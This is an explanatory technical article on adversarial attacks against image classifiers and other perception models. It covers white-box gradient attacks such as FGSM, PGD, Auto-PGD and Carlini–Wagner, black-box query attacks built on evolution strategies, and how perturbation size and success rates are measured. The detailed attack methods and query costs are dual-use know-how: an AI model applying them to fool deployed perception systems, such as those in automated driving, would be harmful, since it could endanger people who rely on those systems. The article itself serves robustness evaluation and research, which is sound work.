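# White-box and evolution-strategy black-box attacks on neural perception models: perturbation size and attack effectiveness

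## What do white-box and black-box attacks have access to, and how is a perturbation measured?

A neural perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the scene. For example, an image classifier gives a photograph one label from a fixed set, and a depth estimator gives every pixel a distance. These models can be highly accurate on ordinary images and still fail on an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, the difference between it and the original a perturbation, and the procedure that finds the perturbation an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception among the driving tasks that adversarial examples threaten.

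Engineers attack their own models because the smallest image change that causes an error is a measure of a model's robustness. A white-box attack computes the perturbation from the model's gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each pixel value. A black-box attack can only submit images and read the model's outputs. Evolution strategies are a family of black-box methods that submit a population of trial images and compare the outputs to choose the next population.

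In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and changed every input value of the classifier GoogLeNet by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. This corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks the same to a human viewer, but the classifier's label changes. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the labels as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it.

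Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of small changes across many inputs. Given the perturbed image x + δ, a linear unit with weights w outputs w·x + w·δ. If every component of δ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the second term equals εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A 224×224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the output shifts by about 5.9, although each input moves by less than half a per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its signs do not line up with the weights, so its expected contribution is zero. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. An attacker therefore needs to know which direction to change each pixel, and the levels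 of access differ in how easily they provide that information.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, state the problem in a form that fits both kinds of attack. Let h be the classifier, x the original image and y its true label. The task is to find the perturbation δ that

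maximises ℓ(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The loss ℓ measures how much the output disagrees with the true label, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation in the p-norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Each pixel value of x + δ must also stay within its valid range so that the result is still an image.

This version is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce a chosen wrong label t, so it maximises −ℓ(h(x + δ), t) instead. The targeted task is strictly harder, and its difficulty depends on which label is chosen. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports a best case (the easiest wrong class for each image), an average case (a random wrong class) and a worst case (the hardest wrong class).

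Both versions assume that the image's true label has not changed. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, states this assumption explicitly. This assumption is why the perturbation needs a budget. Without one, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon and count this as a successful attack.

### What the attacker can see

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, training data included. Computing a perturbation takes less than that. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, for which the attacker needs the architecture and the weights. NIST concedes that the assumption is a strong one and gives the reason for making it anyway: it tests a system against the worst case. (Roith and colleagues write "open-box" and "closed-box" for the same distinction.)

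Black-box attackers can have different levels of access to a model's output. With the most access, they see a score for every class and can track the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) treats the attack as a search that pushes this margin below zero, where the label flips. The scores are useful because the attacker can see the margin shrink long before the label flips. With top-k access, the model returns scores for only its few most likely classes. With label-only access, it returns no scores, and most small changes to the image have no visible effect on the output. Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that use only the final label are called decision-based.

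Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries an attack needs at each level of access. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target classes, and changed each pixel value by at most 0.05. All three attacks used NES, an evolution strategy that estimates a gradient from scores.

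| What the model returns | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The steep rise comes from the extra steps an attack needs when it sees less of the model's output. When only the top class is visible, the attacker cannot start from the original image, because the target class does not appear in the answer. Ilyas and colleagues instead start from a picture of the target class and change it step by step towards the original, keeping the target class visible in the answer throughout. With labels alone, they must also estimate a score. They add random noise to the current image many times and record how well the target label survives, so each score requires a whole batch of queries. They cite a commercial image classifier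 that charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that rate, the median attack would cost less than $30 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only.

The table compares particular attacks, so it doesn't measure the value of the information itself. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls score-based attacks generally stronger than decision-based ones, and the first and last rows are consistent with this. But Suya and colleagues retested the middle case using targeted attacks, with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. Their adaptation of a random-search method clearly beat the NES attack, and a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly beat both. Since an attacker can always ignore a score, more information can never make the best possible attack weaker. The published top-k attacks were not very good, and Suya and colleagues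 found only one in the literature designed for that setting.

The realistic grade of access depends on the system. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's commercial vision service, it returned at most ten classes, with scores that did not sum to one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the label-only category, argues that deployed systems rarely reveal scores of any kind. By contrast, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can make unlimited queries but cannot see the weights.

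All the black-box attacks so far are query attacks, which use the target's outputs to refine the perturbation. A transfer attack does not need those outputs. The attacker runs a white-box attack on a substitute model and submits the resulting image to the target, hoping that both models err on it. The attack uses the substitute's gradient, but it counts as black-box because the attacker never sees inside the target. Transfer works often enough to matter, though Ilyas and colleagues note that it is unreliable for targeted attacks. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, which is not apparent from the term "black-box". Hybrid attacks combine the two methods, for example by using a substitute to find a good starting point and queries to refine it.

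### How large is a perturbation?

Carlini and Wagner describe the three common measures of perturbation size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. They count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values differ.

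One perturbation of a 224×224 colour image might shift every value by 0.05, or 12.75 of the 255 grey levels. Another might change one pixel as far as the scale allows, and a third might do the same to every pixel in a 50×50 square, which covers 5% of the image.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on every value | 0.05 | 19.4 | 50,176 |
| One pixel, fully changed | up to 1 | up to 1.73 | 1 |
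| 50×50 patch, fully changed | up to 1 | up to 86.6 | 2,500 |

The figures for the pixel and the patch are upper limits, because a value that starts at mid-grey can move by only half the scale. The order of the three perturbations still depends on the norm. The faint change across the whole image is the smallest in ℓ∞, the middle one in ℓ2 and the largest in ℓ0. In ℓ2, fully changing one pixel is equivalent to shifting the whole image by little more than one grey level, and the patch is equivalent to a shift of about 57 levels. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningful only if the norm is named. For example, a model shown to withstand every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.05 has not been tested on the single-pixel change, which far exceeds that limit.

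An ℓ2 length also grows with the number of values in the image, so a uniform shift of 0.05 measures 19.4 on the image above but only 2.8 on a 32×32 colour image. The size of a perturbation also depends on the input scale. The 0.007 in the panda example is one step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's scale, but the same step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms follows human vision closely, and use them because earlier work did.

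Customary ℓ∞ budgets vary with the kind of experiment. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) evaluates ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attack at 4/255. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) runs query attacks on standard ImageNet classifiers at 8/255. For transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) allows 16/255, which it calls common practice. The first and last of these budgets differ by a factor of four, so success rates measured under them are not a fair comparison of white-box and black-box methods.

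### Two experimental designs

An experimenter can fix ε in advance and count how many attacks succeed within it. Or the experimenter can insist on success and ask how small the perturbation can become:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to h assigning x + δ a label other than y.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how the smallest successful perturbation for each image relates to the success rate at a fixed budget. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for four images measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. A budget of 0.05 then gives a success rate of 75%, and a budget of 0.03 gives 50%. Plotting the share of images that withstand the attack at each budget ε gives a robustness–perturbation curve, and a fixed-budget experiment measures one point on it.

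Comparing two models at a single value of ε can mislead, because their curves may cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from its usual value and ranked a set of defended models again, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞. The choice between minimising the perturbation and fixing a budget can also favour one family of attacks. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, black-box methods that estimate a gradient are better at minimising the perturbation, while gradient-free methods tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in ℓ∞.

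Neither design finds the true minimum perturbation. Every attack is an approximate search, so the smallest perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on that minimum, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### What the experiments report

The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so it also reflects the model's errors on clean inputs. For an untargeted attack, robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, so a classifier with 80% accuracy on clean images has a robust accuracy of 40% against an attack with a 50% success rate. This doesn't hold for targeted attacks, because an attack can miss its target class and still cause a misclassification. Ilyas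 and colleagues count such an attempt as a failure.

A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, and a query budget caps how many an attack may use on an image. *GRAPE* (2026) counts queries up to the first misclassified candidate and counts a failed attack as using the full budget. *Opportunistic Target Selection* reports an average that treats failures this way and another limited to images on which both compared methods succeed. Such averages can differ widely. If nine attacks succeed after 500 queries each and a tenth fails after using its full budget of 10,000, the mean is 500 over the successes and 1,450 over all ten. White-box attacks need a different unit because computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. Scionis and colleagues count each pass as a query.

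Severity is how wrong the output becomes. It matters most for models that don't output class labels. A depth estimator that places a car at 21 metres instead of 20 has made an error, and so has one that places it at 60. The experimenter has to choose a threshold to decide whether either error counts as a successful attack, but can measure the size of the error without one.

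## How does a white-box attack use the gradient?

A white-box attack starts from the gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value. Let L(x) be the loss on image x with the true label held fixed, and let w be the gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + w·δ.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used in the panda example, treats this approximation as exact and makes w·δ as large as the budget permits. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value move by up to ε independently of the others, so the best perturbation moves each one the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

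δ = ε·sign(w).

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the size of each gradient entry doesn't affect the best step, because changing one input value doesn't limit how much the others can change. Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others, so the best step is δ = ε·w/‖w‖₂, which changes the most influential values most.

For a linear two-class model, FGSM does the most damage possible within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the digits.

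### Why noise of the same size has so little effect

The FGSM step raises the linear loss by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. If each pixel value instead moves by ε in a direction chosen by a coin toss, the change in the loss has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂.

The advantage of the directed step is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If the d gradient entries behave like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π). Then ‖w‖₁ is about ds√(2/π), ‖w‖₂ is about s√d, and the ratio is √(2d/π). For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the ratio is about 310.

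So a directed change of one grey level, which is too small to see, raises the loss as much as a typical random pattern of 310 grey levels, more than the 256 levels in an 8-bit image. The figure depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the image. It would be 388 if all the entries had the same magnitude, and about 25 if only 1,000 of them were non-zero and Gaussian.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained a network on MNIST to resist attack. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images, called adversarial training, reduced that error to 17.9%. Training on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced the error on FGSM images only to 86.2%, because random patterns barely align with the gradient.

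### What one gradient costs

Computing the gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the loss and stores the output of every layer. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back towards the image, using the chain rule to obtain each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it. Because the loss is a single number, one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every pixel value. An attacker who instead changed one value at a time and measured the effect would need 150,528 extra forward passes, one for each value, to get the same information. Computing the gradient for a larger image still takes two passes, though each pass is slower.

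### From one step to many

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image, then moves to the edge of the perturbation budget, where the gradient may be different. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and argues that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because the score can rise fairly steadily along a path even if its slope changes many times. The linear approximation seems accurate enough to explain why FGSM works, but not to make a single step reliable.

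Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, tested gradient attacks on four ImageNet classifiers without defences. The single-step attack, FGSM, succeeded on 55% to 73% of images, depending on the classifier, while an attack that took several smaller steps and recomputed the gradient each time succeeded on at least 98.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this repeated attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, with step size α, its update is

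xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ))).

The projection Π returns the image to the permitted region by clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. With ε = 8 grey levels and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step upwards has no effect, but if the gradient changes sign the value moves back to 106. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

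PGD's result depends on its starting point, so the attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and a careful evaluation repeats it from several random starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much more effective the attack becomes with more steps and restarts. They attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network, which had 98.8% accuracy on clean images, with a budget of 0.3.

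| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but the final losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. The restarts in the table still helped, presumably because a slightly higher loss can change the label of a borderline image. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the whole permitted region, and Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

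### Momentum and automatic step sizes

Plain PGD uses only the current gradient, so it can zigzag or stop at a poor local maximum. Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ)/‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α·sign(gₖ₊₁).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and setting μ = 0 gives the iterative attack without momentum. Dividing each new gradient by its norm ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps of size α = ε/T, the perturbation cannot exceed the limit ε.

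Dong and colleagues' results show that momentum helps transfer attacks but not white-box attacks on undefended classifiers, although they say it raises success rates in both white-box and black-box attacks. The plain iterative white-box attack already succeeded almost every time, and adding momentum changed its success rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. In the transfer attacks, perturbations computed on the classifier Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 48.8% of cases with momentum and 22.8% without it.

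The step size matters more to a white-box attack. If it is too large, the attack keeps jumping over the maximum, and if it is too small, the attack runs out of steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that PGD with a fixed step usually stops improving after a few iterations, so a high iteration count says little about an attack's strength. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step as it goes. In the ℓ∞ case its update is

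uₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + ηₖ·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step, and the second blends it with the previous movement. The step size ηₖ starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 iterations fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, the algorithm halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

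- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Early checkpoints are far apart, which leaves time to explore, and later ones are closer together as the search narrows. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

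Auto-PGD with the usual loss beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, where a very large fixed step happened to work best. The average improvement was small, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest PGD variant.

### Which loss to climb

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The usual choice is the cross-entropy. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, called a logit, and let pᵢ be the probability that the network computes from the logits. For true class y, the cross-entropy is

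−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the classes i ≠ y.

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the true class leads a single rival by 20 logits, for example, the factors in front of ∇z_y and ∇zᵢ are about two billionths. An attack can still use the sign of a tiny gradient, but not of one that the computer has rounded to zero. Croce and Hein found a published model for CIFAR-10 (a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes) for which almost every gradient entry was exactly zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant changed none of the model's decisions, but it restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective.

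The margin loss avoids this form of saturation by using the logits directly:

max(zᵢ over i ≠ y) − z_y.

A positive value means a wrong label, but a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) illustrates this with two perturbations of the same image. One lowered the true class's probability to 30%, but the strongest rival class had 20%, so the attack failed with a cross-entropy of 1.196. The other left the true class at 35% and raised a rival to 57%, so it succeeded with a lower cross-entropy of 1.057. In the paper's tests on adversarially trained models, PGD missed between 1.5% and 3% of images in this way.

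Croce and Hein found that switching the strongest PGD variant from cross-entropy to the margin loss cut average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%, about five times the gain from Auto-PGD's step sizes. Results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that the loss matters more than the step sizes, though less consistently. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD raised PGD's success rate from 46.9% to 47.7%, while a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget reached 50.6%. On a model with basic adversarial training, the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly worse than PGD.

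The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The resulting difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount. With Auto-PGD, it reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53% and was never more than five percentage points behind the margin loss on any model.

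No choice of loss helps if part of the model blocks the gradient. The common ReLU activation has no derivative at zero, but this causes little trouble in practice because it has one everywhere else. Rounding is worse because its derivative is zero wherever it exists. In a simple case of gradient masking, a model rounds pixel values before classifying them, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow even though images that fool the model still exist.

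### Looking for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget, while minimal-perturbation attacks look for the smallest change that succeeds. For a linear model, the nearest point where the true class ties with a rival is at an ℓ2 distance of m/‖v‖₂ or an ℓ∞ distance of m/‖v‖₁, where m is the true class's logit minus the rival's and v is the gradient of that difference. DeepFool steps to the tie point estimated this way, recomputes the gradient because the network is not linear, and repeats until the label changes.

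Carlini and Wagner instead put the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack into one objective. For a target class t, they

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f = max(max(zᵢ over i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ).

The function f is a targeted margin loss that stops decreasing once the target class leads by κ. With κ = 0, once the target class is ahead, the optimization only shrinks the perturbation. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the perturbation size. The attack fails if c is too small and produces an unnecessarily large perturbation if c is too large, so Carlini and Wagner use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works.

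An attack can keep pixel values valid without clipping by writing the attacked image as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimising u, which can take any value. If the objective includes clipping instead, its derivative becomes zero once a value has gone well past the limit, so the optimiser has no gradient to bring that value back.

In their comparison of losses on MNIST, the margin loss again did better. With random target classes, both cross-entropy and the margin loss succeeded every time, but the average ℓ2 perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. The reason is again saturation. The cross-entropy gradient was hundreds of thousands of times smaller near the original image than near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole path between them.

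These attacks can find changes so small that saving the result as an 8-bit image erases part of them. Carlini and Wagner therefore round every pixel value and, if the attack then fails, adjust one value at a time to restore it. Finding such small changes also takes a lot of computation. Their comparison used 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image, although 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result.

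A fixed-budget attack can also find minimal perturbations if the experimenter searches for the smallest ε at which it succeeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack, with 100% as a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD combined with such a search scored 97.5%. The lowest-ranked Carlini–Wagner implementations scored about 62%, though they were allowed far fewer passes than the original attack used. Under ℓ2, Auto-PGD tied for first with DDN, a minimal-perturbation attack whose step length does not depend on the gradient's size.

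### The attacks in standard use

Liu and colleagues write that PGD and its variants, such as Auto-PGD, have almost become the universal benchmark for robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates its models with AutoAttack, the package that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD. It also relies on RobustBench, a public benchmark for comparing defended models.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with a targeted DLR loss, once per target class. It also runs FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack, against nine target classes. Each of these 19 white-box runs uses up to 100 iterations, for a total of up to 1,900 per image. The final component is Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. For all but two, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers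 had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

Researchers often run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter on its models, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images, while acknowledging that the attack fails on some borderline images as a result. Even the full version of AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues report that their own gradient attack, which first lowers the true class's probability and then raises that of the most likely wrong class, performs about as well as AutoAttack, and that combining the two is more effective than using either alone.

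## How can a population of queries replace the gradient?

A black-box attacker can't run the backward pass, but can still measure how the loss changes when the image does. The finite differences method changes one pixel value at a time, so it requires at least one query per value. Inception v3 takes 299×299 colour images, or 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient requires 268,204 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Stepping both up and down from each value is more accurate but takes 536,406 queries. An iterative attack would need this many queries at every step.

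Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the pixel values at once, in random directions, and combine the resulting scores into a rough estimate of the gradient. A population of 50 queries is enough to produce an estimate usable in an attack.

### From scores to a gradient

Let u be a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance one, where d is the number of pixel values. NES replaces the loss of a single image with the average loss over a cloud of noisy copies:

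J(x) = E[L(x + σu)].

The search width σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A noisy copy z = x + σu has a Gaussian density π(z|x) centred on x, so J(x) is the integral of L(z)π(z|x) over all z. Moving x changes the density but not the loss at any fixed z, so the gradient of J is the integral of L(z)∇π(z|x). The identity ∇π = π∇log π, often called the log-likelihood trick, turns this integral back into an average:

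∇J(x) = E[L(z)∇log π(z|x)].

For a Gaussian, ∇log π(z|x) is (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

∇J(x) = E[L(x + σu)u]/σ.

The right-hand side contains no derivative of the network. The attacker draws random directions, queries the network on the noisy images, and averages the directions weighted by loss. Directions that raise the loss get more weight than directions that lower it, so the average tends to point along the gradient.

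In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If the original image has a loss of 2 and the noise changes it by about 0.001, all the weights are nearly equal and the small differences between them hardly matter. Ilyas and colleagues solve this with antithetic pairs: whenever the population contains a direction u, it also contains −u. With m pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2mσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)]uᵢ.

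The original loss and the effect of curvature are the same on both sides, so they cancel. For small σ, the difference in brackets is close to 2σ(w·uᵢ), where w is the gradient at x. Each pair therefore measures the slope along one random direction. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, describes NES as finite differences along random directions instead of single pixels.

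An attacker can also measure L(x) once and subtract it from every score. This one-sided estimate tests almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries, but the curvature no longer cancels. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) compares both versions and finds that the distribution of the random directions makes little difference to an attack's success. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception v3 with a one-sided estimate. Their attack needed 1,309 queries on average, compared with 1,718 for NES, and had a slightly higher success rate. The extra directions may explain the difference, though other settings of the two attacks could contribute.

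The name NES is slightly misleading here. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) point out in *AdvFlow* that attack papers use the ordinary gradient of J, while the "natural" gradient also corrects for the shape of the search distribution. For a Gaussian of fixed width, this correction multiplies the gradient by σ², which only changes the step size.

### The gradient of a smoothed loss

NES estimates the gradient of J, which is a smoothed version of the loss. Roith and colleagues express the relationship as

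∇J(x) = E[∇L(x + σu)].

The estimate therefore approximates the average gradient in the cloud around x, so details of the loss much narrower than σ disappear. Suppose the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its derivative is zero on either side, but the smoothed loss rises gradually over a few σ. A population can detect that slope if some of its members land beyond the threshold. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of a grey level, so their smoothed loss differs little from the original unless the original changes very abruptly.

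### NES inside PGD

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues is projected gradient descent with the estimate in place of the true gradient:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + η·sign(ĝₖ)).

At each step, the attacker draws a new population around the current image, computes ĝₖ from the scores, and takes a step of size η. A targeted attack tries to increase the log-probability of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues used populations of 50, a step size of 0.01 and momentum, with the same settings for every image.

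With full scores, the attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, which is 231 populations and about 4% of the queries that finite differences would need for a single gradient. The earlier version of the paper reports a mean of 24,780 queries for the same success rate of 99.2%, so some images needed many more queries than the median.

Ilyas and colleagues say that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients. But they didn't compare the attacks directly, because the main earlier attack limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbation and theirs limited the ℓ∞ size. The earlier attack also avoided estimating every pixel's slope at every step, so it used fewer queries than full finite-difference gradients would require.

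The label-only attack uses the same estimator but needs more queries, largely because it computes each score from 50 noisy copies of an image. A population of 50 scores therefore takes 2,500 queries per gradient estimate.

NES can also use scores that are averages over many versions of an image. In the earlier version of the paper, the attackers wanted ten images to keep their target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees. With ε = 0.1, an average of 95.7% of the rotated copies received the target label, and the attack used an average of 3.78 million queries per image.

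### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

For small σ, the estimate is ĝ = (1/m) Σ (w·uᵢ)uᵢ. Suppose the true gradient w has length 1. Then ĝ·w averages 1, while the squared length of ĝ averages (m + d + 1)/m. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is therefore about

√(m/(m + d + 1)).

A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular.

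| Colour image | Pixel values (d) | Cosine with 25 pairs | Queries for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.090 | about 2,050 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.013 | about 100,000 |
| 299×299 | 268,203 | 0.010 | about 179,000 |

On a 224×224 image, an estimate from 50 queries points more than 89 degrees away from the gradient. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues leads to the same formula for random directions of length 1, except with d − 1 in place of d + 1. *QEBA* (2020), which analyses an attack that works along the boundary between two classes, gives a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 perpendicular directions at this image size. The formula above gives 0.026, without the factor between 2/π and 1 that *QEBA*'s estimate includes.

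Ilyas and colleagues support their estimator with a different result. They state that, with high probability, the squared length of the estimate differs from that of the true gradient by only a small fraction, and that the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the image. This result does not constrain the estimate's direction, which an attack needs more than its length, because taking the sign of the estimate or rescaling it to a fixed length discards the original length.

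Even as a claim about length, the result does not hold for ĝ when m is much smaller than d. The underlying theorem applies to the list of m measured slopes, which is a projection of the gradient and, after scaling, has approximately the same length. The earlier version of the paper states the bound for this projection. But the attacker builds ĝ by multiplying each slope by a random vector with d entries. With 25 pairs on a 224×224 image, the squared length of ĝ averages about 6,000 times that of the gradient.

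The poor alignment is not specific to NES. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proves that when the queries are far fewer than the pixel values, NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, which finds the shortest vector consistent with all the measured slopes. It also proves that least squares is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. With as many directions as pixel values and no measurement error, however, least squares recovers the gradient exactly, while the NES estimate has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the gradient.

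### Why weak steps add up

The gradient estimate ĝ from 25 pairs can still be useful under an ℓ∞ budget, even though its cosine with the true gradient is only 0.013, because the step changes every pixel value. If the entries of the gradient are roughly Gaussian, a step along sign(ĝ) raises the loss by the white-box gain multiplied by the cosine. On a 224×224 image, the white-box step has about 310 times the effect of a typical random pattern, so the step from 25 pairs has about 4 times the effect of that pattern, although only 50.4% of its signs are correct.

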